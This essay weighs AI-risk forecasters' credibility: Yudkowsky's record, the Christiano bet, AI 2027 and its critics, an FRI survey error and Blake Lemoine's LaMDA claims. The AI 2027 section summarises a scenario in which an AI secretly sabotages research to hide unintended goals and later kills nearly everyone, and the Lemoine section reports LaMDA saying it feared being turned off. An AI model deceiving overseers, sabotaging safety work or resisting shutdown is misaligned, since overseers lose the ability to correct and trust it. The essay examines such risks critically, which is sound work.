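When Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about superintelligent machines, around 2000, almost nobody specialised in their dangers, whereas Ted Chiang wrote about subjects that already had specialists. Yudkowsky has no degree and taught himself. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, names him and Nick Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising the worry about AI, and thinks Yudkowsky has probably spent more time on it than anyone else. By then Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, but Garfinkel advises people not to rely too much on his estimates.

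### From building AI to warning about it

At first Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligent machine as soon as possible. In 1999, when he was about 20, he was more afraid of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it virtually certain that people would use it as a weapon. He hoped that superintelligence would come first and prevent this. As Garfinkel understands it, this hope was a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Yudkowsky eventually decided that his plans had ignored the hardest part, which was making sure that such a machine's goals would match people's goals. He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003.

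Established researchers took up several of Yudkowsky's ideas. Garfinkel describes Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence as presenting developed versions of Yudkowsky's arguments. The 2010 edition of the standard AI textbook, which Stuart Russell co-wrote, refers readers to Yudkowsky's work on designing "friendly" AI. In 2015 Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two others published a paper on "corrigibility", an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and safety researchers still use the word. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, commented on Garfinkel's essay that Bostrom might well have written his book without Yudkowsky, and that Russell might have given the same talks.

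Collins and Evans would call this contributory expertise, because others in the field build on Yudkowsky's work. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, he acquired it without a qualification, and no university offered one in AI safety in 2000. But his expertise is in the theory of how advanced AI could go wrong. Yudkowsky's early attempts to design an AI, which included a new programming language called Flare, led to nothing, as far as Garfinkel knows. Inventing an argument also doesn't show that someone can judge how likely its conclusion is.

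### Garfinkel's case against deferring to him

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, takes the danger seriously and has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from AI with the wrong goals at a few per cent. But he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time, because Yudkowsky has a history of dramatic, overconfident predictions.

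His first example is the nanotechnology forecast, which failed. His second, which also failed, is Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that his own small team would build an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

Garfinkel's third example comes from a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a small group of programmers to find a few deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated knowledge. AI companies have since made progress mainly by training ever larger systems on enormous amounts of data, which fits Hanson's side better, though Hanson also praised a project, CYC, that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel makes Yudkowsky's forecast sound more extreme than it was.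 He writes that Yudkowsky suggested the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but a footnote shows that Hanson had brought up the figure and that Yudkowsky replied it didn't "sound right" except for the very last stage.

Two further examples concern Yudkowsky's arguments. He recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when his case still relied on a sudden leap in AI capability that many researchers now find less plausible. He later relied on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Shah and others have criticised these arguments. Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

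Garfinkel said that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a fuller survey would give a better impression. He later wrote that he had not properly defended the essay's claim about how much to defer, and that he might drop the example about coherence arguments. His list therefore shows that Yudkowsky has been very confident and badly wrong about a technology more than once, but not how often he is wrong.

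Readers can only ever see extinction predictions that have failed or have not yet come due, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. It is fairer to judge the parts of a forecast that could have come true without killing everyone. One of these, the arrival of nanotechnology by 2010, did not happen.

### The replies to Garfinkel

Some readers objected that Yudkowsky was too young for the early predictions to count, and one compared them to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone, help to start an organisation because of it and spend years working there. He also thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to the current one. Another reader gave Yudkowsky credit for acting on an alarming belief rather than holding it and doing nothing. That may be a good reason to admire him, but it has no bearing on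 whether he was right. His youth is a good reason to discount the first two examples heavily, but not the third, because he was 29 during the debate with Hanson.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a better objection. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that thinkers without such mistakes mostly lack them because they never made big claims. He thought people should use Yudkowsky to decide which ideas to take seriously, but not copy his probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but thought the reliability of his estimates was a separate matter. The first person to propose a theory may be attached to it, and may have been early only because they needed less evidence than everyone else.

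Shah pointed out that the probability of doom from AI matters a great deal to anyone spending money. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is only worthwhile if AI doesn't do so anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI therefore halves the value of that work, and a 99.99% chance reduces it to one ten-thousandth.

Ngo suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected view considerable weight. To illustrate this he supposed that Yudkowsky was 90% sure of the main claims behind his research, while other safety researchers gave them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight produces

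0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is about twice the other researchers' estimate and less than a quarter of Yudkowsky's. The halving and the 30% are guesses, so the result is only as reliable as they are. But the calculation shows that a reader can learn a good deal from someone without being nearly as confident as he is.

### Expertise without feedback

Kahneman and Klein found that skilled judgement needs a regular environment and prompt feedback. Yudkowsky gives similar reasons for trusting the stock market on short-term prices: traders repeatedly learn whether they succeeded, and they earn a great deal by correcting mistakes. Nobody who studies AI catastrophes gets comparable feedback or rewards.

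One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied to Garfinkel that this is why people should look at the quality of someone's reasoning. If no experiment can test the main claims about AI that surpasses people, ignoring the arguments means ignoring most of the evidence. This is good advice for people who can follow the arguments, but it is less useful to newcomers because recognising a good argument is part of expertise. A review of Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits* summarises his view that amateurs can easily find evidence that they are bad at judging which of two disagreeing groups of experts is more reliable.

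People can still develop limited expertise in a field with little feedback. Someone who has worked on AI risk for twenty years knows which objections already have answers and which proposed safeguards have known flaws, and other specialists can check this knowledge. But no one, including Yudkowsky and his calmer critics, has had the practice needed to tell a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 90% one.

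### The disagreement with Christiano over the Olympiad

Yudkowsky has made at least one recent checkable forecast. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually, looked for near-term events on which their predictions differed. They found very few, one of which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025.

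Yudkowsky wrote that his probability was "at least 16%", and that he would have to think more before saying how much higher. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on "Maybe I'll go 8%". Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) and summarised the two positions as below 8% and above 16%. Yudkowsky did not give a higher number, so Christiano later said he would treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

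In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's statement that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. A prediction market on the question later resolved "yes", and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

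No money was at stake. Christiano proposed that a win should give Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which means a factor of two:

If an AI won gold: 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour

If none did: 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour

A reader who had thought them equally reliable on such questions should therefore now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. This is a real but small success, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky's Brier score on this question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, though the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave only 8.6%. By his own account, Yudkowsky has also lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than he expected.

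The result is even weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. If a reader gives Yudkowsky's whole picture of the future a 1 in 20 chance, the odds are 1 to 19. Doubling them gives 2 to 19, which is still a probability under 10%. Even doubling is generous, because it assumes that the forecast followed from the picture. The gold medal was better evidence about AI than about which of the two men to trust. Christiano warned in advance that the bet mostly tested his own intuition about a field he had never worked in, but he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI capability from 30% to perhaps 50%.

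### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, a former software engineer who is now president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, and so cannot know what it would pursue if nobody could stop it. In their view, a system far more capable than people would probably have aims incompatible with human survival, and would achieve them. They call on governments to stop anyone from building such a system.

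The publisher promoted it with praise from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. Neither their fame nor Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is a good guide to whether the argument is right. Critics had for years judged his arguments by his reputation, and Shah had heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Garfinkel, though critical of Yudkowsky, thought that some people made too much of the missing credentials. He also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to defer to him, and has spent a huge amount of time setting out his reasoning so that others can judge it.

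Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, did engage with the reasoning in her review. In her view, the claim that humanity will get only one chance depends on a sudden jump in AI capability, an assumption the book hardly defends. Her objection is close to Garfinkel's complaint about the older arguments. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument does not need a sudden jump. He argued that however gradual the progress, there must be a first time an AI system is able to overpower people, and that safety methods that worked on weaker systems may fail then.

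Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove the danger, but it would give researchers many chances to study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one, and governments more time to react to failures. That should lower the probability of disaster by some amount, which makes it harder to defend the claim that disaster is nearly certain. Readers can follow this exchange without knowing the educational background of any of the three participants.

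### When institutions have poor incentives

Yudkowsky (2017) has also written about when an outsider should trust his own analysis over the experts', in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He starts with the stock market, where an amateur who thinks he has spotted a mispriced share is almost certainly wrong, because thousands of professionals would already have made money by correcting the price. But where nobody gains by correcting an error, it can last for years, and an outsider who notices it may well be right.

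Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money and so costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. The bank's governors would earn no bonus for fixing this, and no one else had the power to. Investors who saw the mistake could not profit from it either, because share prices already reflected it. In 2013 the bank began creating much more money. Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3%, after a trend of falling output.

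Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official data. Output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. Growth in 2013 was about 2.0%, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. He did not conclude that the old policy had been right, but the example no longer shows what Yudkowsky wanted it to show, that events had confirmed an outsider's judgement.

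Yudkowsky took his argument against the bank from economists who blogged, chiefly Scott Sumner, so his judgement was never purely an outsider's. He later found that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too. He was choosing between two groups of experts, which is Goldman's problem of the novice, and the incentives gave him a reason not to side with the bank automatically. The computer scientist Aaronson makes the same point in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, where he writes that many insiders may know a critic is right and be unable to act on it.

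The argument is strongest on the neglect of AI safety. Few academics worked on it before 2015, and Yudkowsky asks whether he should have inferred that there was nothing useful to do. He was right not to, because the lack of research was poor evidence for that conclusion. Academics risked their careers if they took up a strange subject with no journals or funding. Similar reasoning applies to AI companies today, since one that slows down may lose customers to a rival.

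Poor incentives explain how experts could be wrong, but they don't show that a particular critic is right. Critics have incentives too, since a man who has spent his life warning of a disaster would find it painful to decide it was unlikely, and bold predictions attract more readers than cautious ones. Yudkowsky admits in the same chapter that he wrongly endorsed the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity, so noticing a field's problems did not reliably lead him to the right answer.

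### The case for epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, defended nearly the opposite view in the same year. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that a person's considered belief should be whatever an idealised consensus of experts would imply, and that their own impression should count for no more than anyone else's. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, who is equally well informed and good at judging trees, is 40% sure. A stranger who knew only this would average the two and say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because Adam's opinion is not more accurate just because it is his.

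It is hard to fault this when the two people really are equals. Yudkowsky usually replies that he has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them, so he is entitled to expect better results than people who have not, and Lewis asks to see those results. In the discussion below his essay, Lewis credited the rationalist community, the writers and readers who gathered around Yudkowsky's work, with "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". He said that specialists in several fields found the community's answers unsophisticated, and that academic philosophers who had looked at MIRI's work on decision theory were lukewarm or scathing. A defender thought the community's record was very strong and said that new ideas take decades to spread. Neither fully listed the community's hits and misses, so both were relying on their own impressions.

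Lewis allows that some contrarians are right more often than chance, and compares them to venture capitalists, whose investments mostly fail. It makes sense to investigate their ideas without believing them. The comparison fits Yudkowsky's record fairly well. His bets on nanotechnology, the basement AI and Taubes were bad, but his claim that AI safety deserved serious study was a very good one.

Modesty has drawbacks too. If everyone deferred to the consensus, nobody would discover that it was wrong, and in 2000 a strictly modest person would have had little reason to believe that AI was dangerous. Lewis answers that people can work on an unpopular idea while admitting that it is probably mistaken. This is consistent, but few people would devote twenty years to something they expected to fail.

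The larger difficulty is deciding whose consensus to adopt. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament and the AI researchers in the large surveys gave very different estimates of the risk. Someone who wants to defer has to choose among these groups, which requires some judgement about the subject itself. Modesty is still a reason to doubt near-certainty, because every group's median estimate is far below it.

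Deference can also distort a consensus by counting some opinions twice. If Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam, and Charlie then arrives with an independent opinion of 40%, the three figures he sees or holds average

(80 + 60 + 40) ÷ 3 = 60%

although the original opinions average only 53%. Lewis's remedy is for people to report two numbers, one for how things look to them and another for what they believe after allowing for everyone else's views. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky usually states the first kind while more cautious researchers state the second, which would make him look more extreme beside them than he is. Commenters on Garfinkel's essay could not agree on his real figure. One said that Yudkowsky's numbers near 99.99% assumed there would be no "miracles", and guessed that his actual estimate was about 95%.

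## AI 2027: an essayist, a former OpenAI employee and forecasters write a scenario

Yudkowsky mostly warns about where AI development will end and gives few dates for the steps on the way. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that five authors published online in April 2025, dates nearly every step. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its best models early in 2027. By March OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer, by August it has a system that beats people at every part of AI research, and by December it has a superintelligence. During training, its system Agent-4 acquires aims that its makers did not intend, and it secretly sabotages research that might reveal them. In October someone leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to slow down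 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

The story has two endings. If the committee presses on, AI systems come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down, the company switches to a safer design in time, though power may still end up with a small group of people.

The title suggests more confidence in the date than the authors had. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but that it was less than 50% likely to arrive by then. To illustrate with invented numbers, a forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and the rest to later years or never. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the total chance passes 50% only in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* told readers to treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four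 in five plausible futures would be slower. In November 2025, the authors added a note about the date to the scenario's website.

### Who supplied what

Daniel Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the plot. He had worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly.

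Kokotajlo's best credential was a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that models would reason in written steps, that the United States would restrict chip exports and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed some errors. Kokotajlo had expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He had also expected a flood of AI propaganda, which did not appear.

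This is a strong record, because he wrote down specific claims years in advance. But Alexander is a colleague who picked examples afterwards and did not count every prediction, as Arb tried to do for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. A correct forecast also deserves less credit if most well-informed people expected the same thing at the time.

Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative and has researched how to make AI models robust. He is close to what Leech and Yagudin had recommended, a machine-learning researcher who enjoys forecasting. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, describes how the team divided the work. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI, joined in mid-2024 and drafted much of the later text. Romeo Dean, a computer science student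 at Harvard, forecast computing power and security. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, who did not necessarily endorse the scenario.

Alexander, the psychiatrist who in 2015 had listed AI researchers worried about AI risk, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. He took no credit for the forecast or for most of the writing, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor who appears beside an expert on famine. His lack of training in AI is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the forecast.

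### What a skilled writer adds

Lifland thinks Alexander probably contributed a great deal to the project's success. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Better prose probably got many of them to read and understand claims they would otherwise have skipped, though it gave them no new evidence about AI.

The authors spent some time trying to write a happy ending in which the world slows down for long enough to solve the safety problem properly, but they couldn't make the politics seem realistic. They learned this by having to work out a concrete plot, and could have learned it even if their writing had been dull.

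Here, as in fiction, a vivid chain of events can feel likelier than it is. Suppose a reader gives 80% to each of five steps, assuming each time that the earlier ones have happened: AI automates programming, this sets off an intelligence explosion, China stays close behind, the AI develops hostile aims, and officials press on regardless. The chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

A reader who accepts each step may finish the story believing it, even though the reader's own estimates give it only about a one-in-three chance of happening. Further detail makes the story less likely still. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular aims that the AI has in the story. At 15%, the chance of the whole story happening falls to about 5%.

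This arithmetic counts against the story but not equally against its warning. An AI takeover wouldn't require those exact aims or a biological weapon, and its probability is the sum over every way it could happen. A plot made up only of the likeliest events would be misleading too. Lifland gives the example of something "super crazy" that has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is

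1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

A realistic scenario therefore has to include some improbable events, and critics can then call each of them far-fetched.

Lifland had hoped a concrete story would prompt others to write rival ones. Some did, but he was disappointed by how little good work followed. Readers who wanted to judge whether the story was believable had to turn to its five technical appendices.

### How the timeline model worked

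The appendix on timelines estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the programming in AI research better than the best people, and far faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods used METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025 the best systems could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The forecasters estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and how fast time horizons were doubling, then calculated when AI systems would reach the required length. A program repeated the calculation many times with varied estimates to produce a range of dates.

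The forecasters disagreed widely about the target. Lifland set it at tasks that take a person ten years, while a colleague set it at tasks that take six weeks. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the horizon has to double about 16 times to reach Lifland's target and 10 times to reach the colleague's. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching them would take roughly 73 months and 45 months, respectively.

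Lifland gave a 45% chance to such steady doubling and another 45% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This gives about 37 months for Lifland's target and 29 for his colleague's, so the two targets are reached only eight months apart even though they differ eightyfold. The model then moved the dates earlier again, on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research as it improved.

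The authors preferred their second method. It estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, then added the time AI would need to get from good test scores to real work, where tasks are longer, messier and harder to check.

### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) examined the appendix and its computer code. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, says he is no expert on AI. He mostly kept to the model's structure and its fit to the data, which someone who builds models for a living can judge, and declined to say much about the guesses about future AI. Ballantyne recommends such restraint to experts outside their field.

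His main objection was to the faster curve. The formula never gives more than 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches infinity within four years whatever AI can do at the start. A Reddit user had shown how odd this was by changing the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which still left the middle of 2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder. In the formula, that change adds about 36 doublings but lengthens the wait for the six-week target only from 29 months to just under 45, so the date comes almost entirely from the shape of the curve.

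titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but he wanted a good reason for choosing it and didn't find one. One of the authors' arguments actually pointed the other way. They said that companies now release models sooner after finishing them, and counted this as a sign of accelerating progress. But if older models sat unreleased for longer, the true gap between old and new models is wider than their release dates suggest, and progress has been slower.

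Past data could not settle which curve was right, because METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. AI 2027's own fast curve matched the past badly once he included the speed-up from using AI in research. Its formula for that speed-up implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up research on algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

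The appendix for the preferred method showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the program never used it. Instead, the forecasters typed in their own dates, some well outside the range that the curve gave. titotal at first called the write-up false for leaving these dates out. He later found them in a table and apologised, though he still thought the write-up would mislead readers. He also found that a graph Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from any version of the model.

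### What the authors conceded and defended

Lifland replied the same day for himself and Kokotajlo, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped the argument about release dates and accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They also promised to explain that the research speed-up made their "exponential" curve faster than exponential. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their central forecast, but later added that it might.

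They still defended the faster curve. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, they argued, its time horizon will be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. Lifland adds that a person who can complete a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires many. These are reasonable grounds for expecting the doublings to speed up at some point, but they don't help much in judging whether this would happen by 2027, which was the model's purpose. Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is perhaps the model's biggest limitation. In a later version he nonetheless gave faster-than-exponential growth a 90% probability, though he allowed for forms so mild that they hardly matter.

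A longer reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the mistakes make the model "bad". In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi praised titotal's detailed work and openness about possible errors, but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

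Lifland and Kokotajlo also called their model the "least bad" available and challenged others to do better. Gregory Lewis, the defender of epistemic modesty, replied in the comments on the critique that a decision-maker could combine many models and give this one very little weight. titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland largely agreed, but pointed out that such plans are hard to make without a rough idea of the odds. *The practical value of flawed models* similarly complains that titotal aimed at the few people who take AI forecasts too seriously and not at the many who do nothing about AI.

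titotal was right about the model, but he did not show that the scenario was impossible. According to Lifland, even someone who is sure there is no built-in acceleration gets more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 if they accept the other assumptions. What the critique took away was the impression that data and code had independently confirmed the authors' hunches. Much of the output simply restated those hunches. A physicist with no special knowledge of AI could establish this because the authors had published their code.

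### The error in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey

titotal helped to correct professional forecasters a few months later. In November 2025 FRI published the first report from LEAP, its expert panel, which included a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. The report gave the result as if the average expert thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised how the question was framed. titotal then raised the matter with FRI and published a full explanation of the error.

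The survey had actually asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. That share can differ greatly from the probability that the rapid scenario will be the closest match. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, slightly nearer to moderate, but expects 40% of the panel to judge it nearer to rapid. She would answer 40%, even though she sees no chance that the rapid scenario will be the better match. "Closest match" is also a weak test, since the rapid scenario could be the closest even if most of what it describes had not happened.

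FRI changed the wording in both the report and its announcement. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the odds that experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline. FRI's staff know far more about surveys of forecasters than most of their readers, but anyone could find this mistake by comparing the question with the sentence that reported the answer. Dafoe and Russell caught Etzioni's mistake in the same way in 2016.

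### How the scenario has fared

In February 2026 the authors marked their own predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario takes 32 months to get from its publication to superintelligence. Stretched to fit the slower pace, that becomes

32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months

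which would put superintelligence in the spring of 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the end of the likely period back to mid-2030.

The 65% is an average of very different results:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
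| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Whether time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on which version of the prediction is used. Progress was on pace, at 1.04 times the predicted speed, compared with a typical run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was only 0.66 times the predicted speed compared with the faulty graph that the authors had shared. Readers who relied on the graph would therefore conclude that AI was well behind schedule, when running the code would have led them to conclude that it was on time.

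Lifland and Kokotajlo had an interest in a good mark because they were grading their own forecasts, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and chose the less flattering of two averages. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, but nearly half of those concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They were more generous with qualitative claims, and judged most of them to be on pace. One reader objected that they had put the leading company up to two months ahead without naming it, which left no way to grade the prediction.

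A review on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out the scenario's low mark for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders replied that most of the shortfall came from a revised estimate of the initial speedup, not from slow growth since. Other forecasters had made similar mistakes. Respondents to a separate survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group that having expected too much from AI that year is not a reason to change their views much.

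Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later after publication. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2028. By the time Lifland spoke to AXRP, that date had moved to about 2030. Lifland's date had moved from about 2031 to 2035, though he was considering 2034 instead, partly because of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the rapid growth in sales of the company's programming tool.

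The marks for 2025 cover only the scenario's early part, which AI 2027 describes as much better grounded than the rest. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mainly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. AI 2027 says its forecasts become substantially more uncertain after that, and that going from a capable AI engineer to superintelligence might plausibly take five times as long as in the story, or a fifth of the time. Epoch AI notes that even people who expect the same test scores can disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they differ on how much the tests reveal about real work.

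The grading for 2025 could not test the scenario's frightening claims that an AI would develop goals its makers did not intend, hide them, and win. Researchers can catch a model deceiving them in an experiment, and *AI 2027* cites such experiments, so a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* slightly overstated the problem in writing that nobody can grade whether a model is "aligned" until something goes properly wrong. But catching a deception confirms only an early step in the scenario, and a model that passes every test might be safe or might just be good at passing tests. The sceptics and the worried experts in FRI's adversarial collaboration nearly agreed about how capable AI would become, but still gave very different odds of catastrophe. Even if Kokotajlo and Lifland were right about every benchmark until 2027, neither group would have to change its mind about whether AI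 will cause a catastrophe.

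## Employees of AI and technology companies

Journalists usually introduce Daniel Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI employee, and they identify many other AI commentators by their current or former employer. Someone who has worked at such a company has passed a demanding hiring process and may have seen things that outsiders haven't. But readers can't tell from the company's name what the person did there, and that work may have nothing to do with the claim being reported.

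### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 the Washington Post published Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), about Blake Lemoine, who believed that Google's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and had started talking to LaMDA the previous autumn to test it for hate speech. He grew concerned when its replies turned to its rights and personhood.

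His evidence was his conversations with LaMDA. The article *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he transcribed nine of them, and that in one the chatbot's replies included claims that it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. He published an "interview" as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), with a note explaining that he and a colleague had joined several sessions together and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's answers. The edits to the prompts matter because a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the question. One of Lemoine's first prompts assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. A program that continues conversations plausibly will tend to agree. Lemoine could have checked whether it would also agree with the opposite assumption.

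Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but outside researchers without that interest also rejected the claim. Most of them had never used LaMDA, but this hardly weakened their objection, because they knew that convincing sentences about feelings are poor evidence that a program has any, as Chiang later argued. Lemoine's access to a secret system therefore added little to his case.

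Lemoine was more careful in private than the headlines suggested. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* quotes his internal report, in which he wrote that nobody could yet say definitively whether the chatbot was sentient. He also told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. Headlines could accurately have called him a priest, but the story would have been much smaller. From the word "Google", readers could tell that he had used a system they could not try, but it also wrongly implied that his job had qualified him to recognise a mind.

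Google put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality and fired him in July. He then said that the chatbot was also racist and biased, as Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot*. Google had assigned him to look for hateful output, so he deserved the most attention on this claim, but it came after sentience in the headline.

### Three people from Google

Mo Gawdat also warns about AI, and interviewers often mention that he worked at Google. Until 2018 he was chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects. In his 2021 book *Scary Smart* he predicts that machines will become far more intelligent than people and argues that people should bring them up well, as parents do with children. Gawdat trained as an engineer, but his senior jobs were in business. Someone with that career knows how a technology company chooses projects and responds when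 a rival gets ahead. That knowledge is relevant to whether a company would delay a profitable product, but much less relevant to how a neural network might acquire goals. He also left Google before any of today's chatbots existed.

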